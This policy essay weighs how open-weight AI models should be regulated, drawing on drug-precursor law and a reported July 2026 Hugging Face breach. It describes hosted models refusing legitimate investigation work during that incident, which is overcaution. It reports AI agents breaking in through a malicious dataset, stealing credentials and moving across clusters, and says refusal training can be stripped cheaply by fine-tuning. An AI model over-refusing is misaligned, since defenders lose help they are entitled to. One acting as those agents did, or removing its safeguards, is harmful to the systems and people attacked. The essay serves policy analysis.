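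**Defenders benefit from access.** Security teams gain from capable open models, whereas police gain little from cold medicine that is easy to convert into methamphetamine. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests using these models to sort through possible software flaws, draft repairs and examine private code that a company can't send to an outside provider. Open models save less money than they seem to, because the team must pay for computing and engineering, and a cheaper model may produce more false reports for people to check.

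Wider access helps defenders, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether it helps them more than it helps attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a repair protects people only after they have installed it. It also says that nobody has measured how much extra defensive work wider access produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

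### Would an open-weight model pass the chemical test?

Under the eCFR, a chemical mixture qualifies for exemption only if people can neither easily use it to make an illegal drug nor readily recover the controlled chemical. For an AI model, the equivalent of the controlled chemical would be a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A weak model has no such ability to recover, so it passes this test regardless of its safeguards.

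An ordinary open-weight model that has the ability and relies on refusal training clearly fails, since a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals and so readily recover the ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that people can prompt the model itself to write harmful examples for the fine-tuning, so an attacker may not even have to collect them.

A model trained on filtered data does much better, since the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood heavy retraining. If "readily" describes what a typical misuser could manage, such a model plausibly meets the recovery condition for biology. It would not meet the condition for hacking skills if the developer had left those in because programmers need them.

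The condition about easy use is harder to apply to the filtered model, because a user can supply the missing information in a question and the model might help them understand it. If a drug trafficker added a controlled chemical to a harmless paint, the DEA presumably wouldn't regulate the paint. By the same logic the filtered model should pass, since the dangerous material came from the user, but paint doesn't help anyone understand what they have added to it.

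Free copying also changes what "readily" should mean. A regulator assessing a chemical can reasonably consider the typical trafficker, who must either do the work or buy from someone who has. For a model, the regulator should instead consider the most capable person willing to share the result. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly tells developers to assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights.

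It is doubtful that even the filtered model meets that stricter standard. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of retraining may cost only tens of dollars in computing, and a well-funded group could pay for the training data once and publish the retrained model. The experiments also used models much smaller than today's best, so they justify a provisional pass at most.

The DEA requires a manufacturer to disclose the complete composition of its mixture. A similar rule would be useful for AI, since Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't say how much data they filtered. The manufacturer must also notify the DEA before it sells a changed recipe, but that rule would achieve little for AI because the person most likely to remove a model's refusals is an outsider who never applied for the exemption.

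### Where the comparison breaks down

The example of the 1,000 misusers makes chemicals look safer than they are. People who defeat a chemical safeguard can also supply others, as bootleggers did when they hired a few chemists and sold the alcohol to the public. But the bootleggers needed more alcohol for every sale, and premises that agents could raid.

The example also counts everyone who obtains an altered model, whether or not they cause harm with it. How many of them do depends on the type of harm. An altered image generator can do nearly everything needed to produce sexual abuse material, so each extra user matters. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, and most of the 1,000 would have neither. For that kind of harm, it matters most whether anyone who could meet those other requirements was unable to remove the safeguard alone.

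We can't estimate from the OxyContin findings how many people would switch to another AI model if one became harder to misuse. Many OxyContin users depended on opioids and would have kept looking for one. Someone who asks a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity may give up after a refusal, though a determined criminal probably won't.

Regulators of drugs and chemicals also had time to learn from experience. Researchers could compare thousands of deaths across states, and the DEA could wait for signs of diversion before it ended an exemption. That approach could still work for common misuse of AI, such as fraud. But a biological attack might be the first clear evidence that a lighter tier had failed.

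## Whether open-weight models should carry lighter duties

The dispute over open-weight models became a public fight in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot itself was a little more modest, saying that K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat some of them at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Soon after the release, news reports said the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

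People in the dispute favour four approaches: keeping duties light, imposing the same duties on open and closed models above some capability level, setting stricter tests for open releases, and placing duties on whoever modifies, hosts or deploys a model.

### Keeping duties light

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. The list had passed 270 names by August 3, but Anthropic did not sign.

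The signatories' main argument is economic. If anyone can build on an advanced model, companies compete to host and adapt it, and customers don't get locked into one provider. The savings can be large. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The signatories also worry about leaving a critical technology in a few hands. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

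The signatories also argue that open models can improve safety because many researchers can examine them, find their weaknesses and develop better safeguards. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

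The argument about inspection is only partly convincing. James Landay argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need fully open-source models. Finding a flaw is also less useful in a model than in ordinary software, because most software users will install a fix, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer version.

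### The attack on Hugging Face

The argument about defenders is better supported. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They submitted real attack commands and malicious code to hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

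The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials to another company.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work". *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies one of the attacking models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also closed. Closed models therefore carried out the attack and hindered the response, which fits the signatories' warning that closed models are not inherently safe.

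Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". In its more cautious written account, the company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, and says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

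Closed providers could solve part of the problem by verifying investigators in advance. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations early access to its cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. But a small company under attack may not be on the list, and it may not want to share stolen passwords with anyone. So open models would still have an advantage for defenders even if hosted ones became less restrictive.

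But attackers get the same advantage. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the provider, and that this risk helped limit their use of AI agents. They can run GLM-5.2 without that risk.

Delangue replies that attackers already use AI agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities. This is a good argument against restricting GLM-5.2 now, since attackers already have it. It is a weaker argument for releasing a much stronger model, which attackers may not yet be able to use in private.

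### Equal duties above a capability threshold

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the letter three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that barring American businesses from Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

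Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the model's own tendency to misbehave. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He suspects that open models carry more risk because nobody can withdraw them, but he thinks testing should settle the question.

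Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the voluntary federal review the White House previewed in August covered only closed models. The framework expressly disclaimed any restriction on open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models to the review.

Equal duties could still produce unequal results, depending on what the evaluators test. Suppose a company offers the same model as a hosted service and as a download. If evaluators test each version with the protections a misuser couldn't remove, the hosted one gets credit for its filters and monitoring, and the download may fail. If they test only what the model can do with its safeguards removed, the two versions get the same result, but the company gets no credit for the monitoring. In his statement, Amodei doesn't say which test he prefers.

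Critics say the proposal suits Anthropic's business. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calls it regulatory capture, meaning that a company uses safety rules to keep out competitors. In August he predicted that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, with long queues for approval while China, which had no such queues, went ahead.

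Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that the crackdown would add nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous ability however the developer had obtained it, and would only hurt cheaper rivals. He adds that mandatory testing could turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

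Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though large chains probably find it easier to comply.

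Amodei and Masnick are partly addressing different dangers when they discuss distillation. Amodei wants the crackdown mainly to keep authoritarian governments from catching up with American AI, which safety tests would not do. Masnick is right that the crackdown would do little about misuse. It would also directly help Anthropic if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, as The Next Web reports the White House alleges.

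The signatories have commercial interests too. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many views about AI safety are sincere but that commercial considerations are a major factor.

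Whether testing is a good idea doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The exemptions would protect most startups and universities, but not a developer with little revenue that gives away a frontier-level model, because the model would be too capable to qualify. The cost of testing could be a real barrier for such a developer, and the government could reduce it by paying for the tests.

### Stricter tests for open releases

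Some researchers want a higher standard for publishing weights because nobody can undo the release. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would allow an open release only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also warn that the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet is not evidence of safety.

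Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access:

- Models for learning have deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may download them and use them anonymously.
- Models for research and business come with registration and monitoring that get stricter as the models become more capable.
- Frontier models are available only to vetted organisations, and their weights stay private.

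An independent body would place each model in the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or safety record called for. If people could remove a model's safeguards, it would get the narrowest access its tier allowed or move up a tier until the developer had better evidence.

Toh and Jain argue that testing the original model reveals little about the copies people will make from it. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 of computing. Evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards before testing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

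Even that may not be enough. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the new model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who had only removed GLM-5.2's refusals in June would probably have missed much of what further training could add by August. Few outsiders have Z.ai's skill and computing power, but a sensible standard would leave some margin for those who do.

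Opponents of a stricter test can say that it amounts to a ban on the best open models, since no safeguard yet reliably survives retraining. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would leave the world market to Chinese developers, whose models may be more dangerous. But he agrees that open models probably need different safety rules from closed ones.

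Supporters of the stricter test can reply that it applies to dangerous abilities, not openness itself. A model that can't do serious harm even without its safeguards would pass. Developers can also use data filtering or removable modules to leave out dangerous knowledge. Hedlin wants the government to fund such work by promising tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery.

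The reply is more persuasive for biology than for cybersecurity, because customers want the programming skills that attackers also use. A strict test in cybersecurity could come fairly close to the ban its opponents fear.

### Duties for modifiers, hosts and deployers

The fourth approach focuses on the people who put a model to use rather than on its original developer. *The Open Weight Paradox*, by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes, argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative may push people towards channels that nobody can audit, and would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only kind an organisation can run itself.

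Gomes would spread responsibility across several groups. Businesses that deploy modified models would face product liability, and platforms could be liable for the unverified deployments they host. Developers would still evaluate their models before release. He puts most of his hope in chips that record training runs and limit the computing available to unverified runs. An international body would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

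At a conference in Lisbon, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argued more narrowly that a business must secure any system it deploys, whether the model inside is open or closed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly makes manufacturers responsible for the free code in their products.

The approach works badly against someone who uses a model in private. A man might download an altered image generator and make sexual abuse images of children on his own computer. He sells nothing, so product liability doesn't apply. No company runs the model for him, and the person who altered it may be anonymous and abroad. Stephen Casper of MIT says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders prefer open models for this purpose because the models work offline, where there are few chances to moderate them. Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

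Gomes's chips could in principle affect private users. But removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that the chips would have to record very small jobs on ordinary machines, and older chips would lack the feature. Gomes recognises the problems of old hardware and civil liberties. The civil liberties problem seems especially serious if the system has to monitor what people do at home.

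Even someone who misuses a model in private usually depends on a website or server company. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed. Lawmakers could require such sites to take down models altered to produce abuse imagery, and could require companies that rent out servers to act on signs of serious misuse. These duties would stop some casual offenders and make the larger models harder to misuse unnoticed. They would not stop a capable group with its own equipment, so they can supplement testing before release but not replace it.

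### How much risk a release adds

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk. People who want light duties tend to compare a new open model with what attackers can already use. Two government institutes have published relevant measurements. The American institute, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out in June 2026. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and clearly behind the strongest closed models. Britain's AISI got a similar result on short tasks, but found that GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

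GLM-5.2 gave people little that customers of closed providers couldn't have had months earlier. It probably added more for an attacker who avoids closed models because the provider might be watching, since that attacker's alternative was an earlier open model.

Saxe's theory that monitoring deters attackers is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse of its closed models between December 2025 and August 2026, so monitoring doesn't deter everyone. Comparing the number of reported cases for closed and open models would be misleading, because Anthropic can see misuse of its own models, whereas a developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Investigations that identify the model behind each attack would provide better evidence, but identifying it isn't easy. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it didn't know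 whether the attacker had used a closed or an open model.

### Attack and defence

The signatories' argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, where it is at least plausible because a company can use a model to find a flaw in its software and repair it the same day. Even there, Amodei doubts that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and neither side has good overall figures. The Hugging Face incident shows that open models can help defenders. But Axios reports that researchers found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, though open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

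To find out whether defenders or attackers benefit more from a new model, researchers would have to measure how quickly defenders patch flaws after its release and how quickly attackers exploit the same flaws. The answer may differ between a large bank and a small hospital with one technician.

Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Masnick calls this fear-mongering without much evidence. There is indeed no record of AI-assisted pandemics to learn from. But it is well established that defences take a long time, and better access to AI might shorten vaccine research without doing much to speed up the work of producing and administering vaccines.

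This is a good reason to set different rules for cybersecurity and biology. A regulator could accept some cybersecurity risk to help defenders and still require strong evidence that a model won't help people make biological weapons.

### Reaching foreign developers

Rules that apply only to American companies may achieve little if the best open models are Chinese. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the voluntary federal review relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. A source familiar with the discussions added, "China doesn't care about that." Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, but thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Hedlin expects an agreement to be easier if both countries publish frontier open-weight models, because each would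 then be accepting similar limits.

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, which suggests that Chinese developers have some concern about the danger. But in late September, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Z.ai was assessing its own product, so neither is an ideal judge of the risk. An agreed standard and an independent evaluator would help. China's government could also use the proposed licences for open releases to require such tests.

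Duties on hosts can regulate some use of Chinese models without China's agreement. A Lawfare article mentions liability for companies that host these models as part of the debate in Washington. Such liability could affect an American company that sells access to Kimi K3, but not someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home. It would therefore burden ordinary customers more than determined attackers.

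### Which exemptions each side could accept

Separating paperwork duties from safety duties makes the dispute look smaller. Paperwork duties include writing technical documents and appointing a local representative, while safety duties include testing a model for dangerous abilities and withholding it if it fails. None of the four camps has published a full list of acceptable exemptions, so those in the table are inferred from each camp's arguments.

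| Duty | Light duties | Equal duties above a threshold | Stricter tests for open releases | Duties on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General documentation and a local representative | Exempt open models | Exempt less capable models | Exempt low-risk models | Exempt developers, but ask deployers for some records |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Mostly voluntary | Exempt less capable models only | Exempt clearly weak models only | Keep for developers |
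| Official power to block a release | None without demonstrated harm | Only through a court, in Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, for dangerous models | A last resort |
| Monitoring and shutdown of downloaded copies | Exempt, because developers can't do it | Exempt, for the same reason | Exempt, but count the lost control against release | Move to hosts and deployers where possible |

All four could accept lighter paperwork for a small open model. Exempting a university group from appointing a European representative, for example, makes nobody less safe. Publishing safety test results is an exception, because users and regulators need them to judge the danger.

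The EU's open-source exemption roughly follows this division. It mainly waives the requirements to provide documentation and appoint a local representative, and it ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. The American review previewed in August instead exempted open models from safety testing itself, however capable they were. Probably only supporters of light duties could accept that exemption, and even they would need to explain why a model that nobody can recall should get less scrutiny before release than one its developer can switch off.
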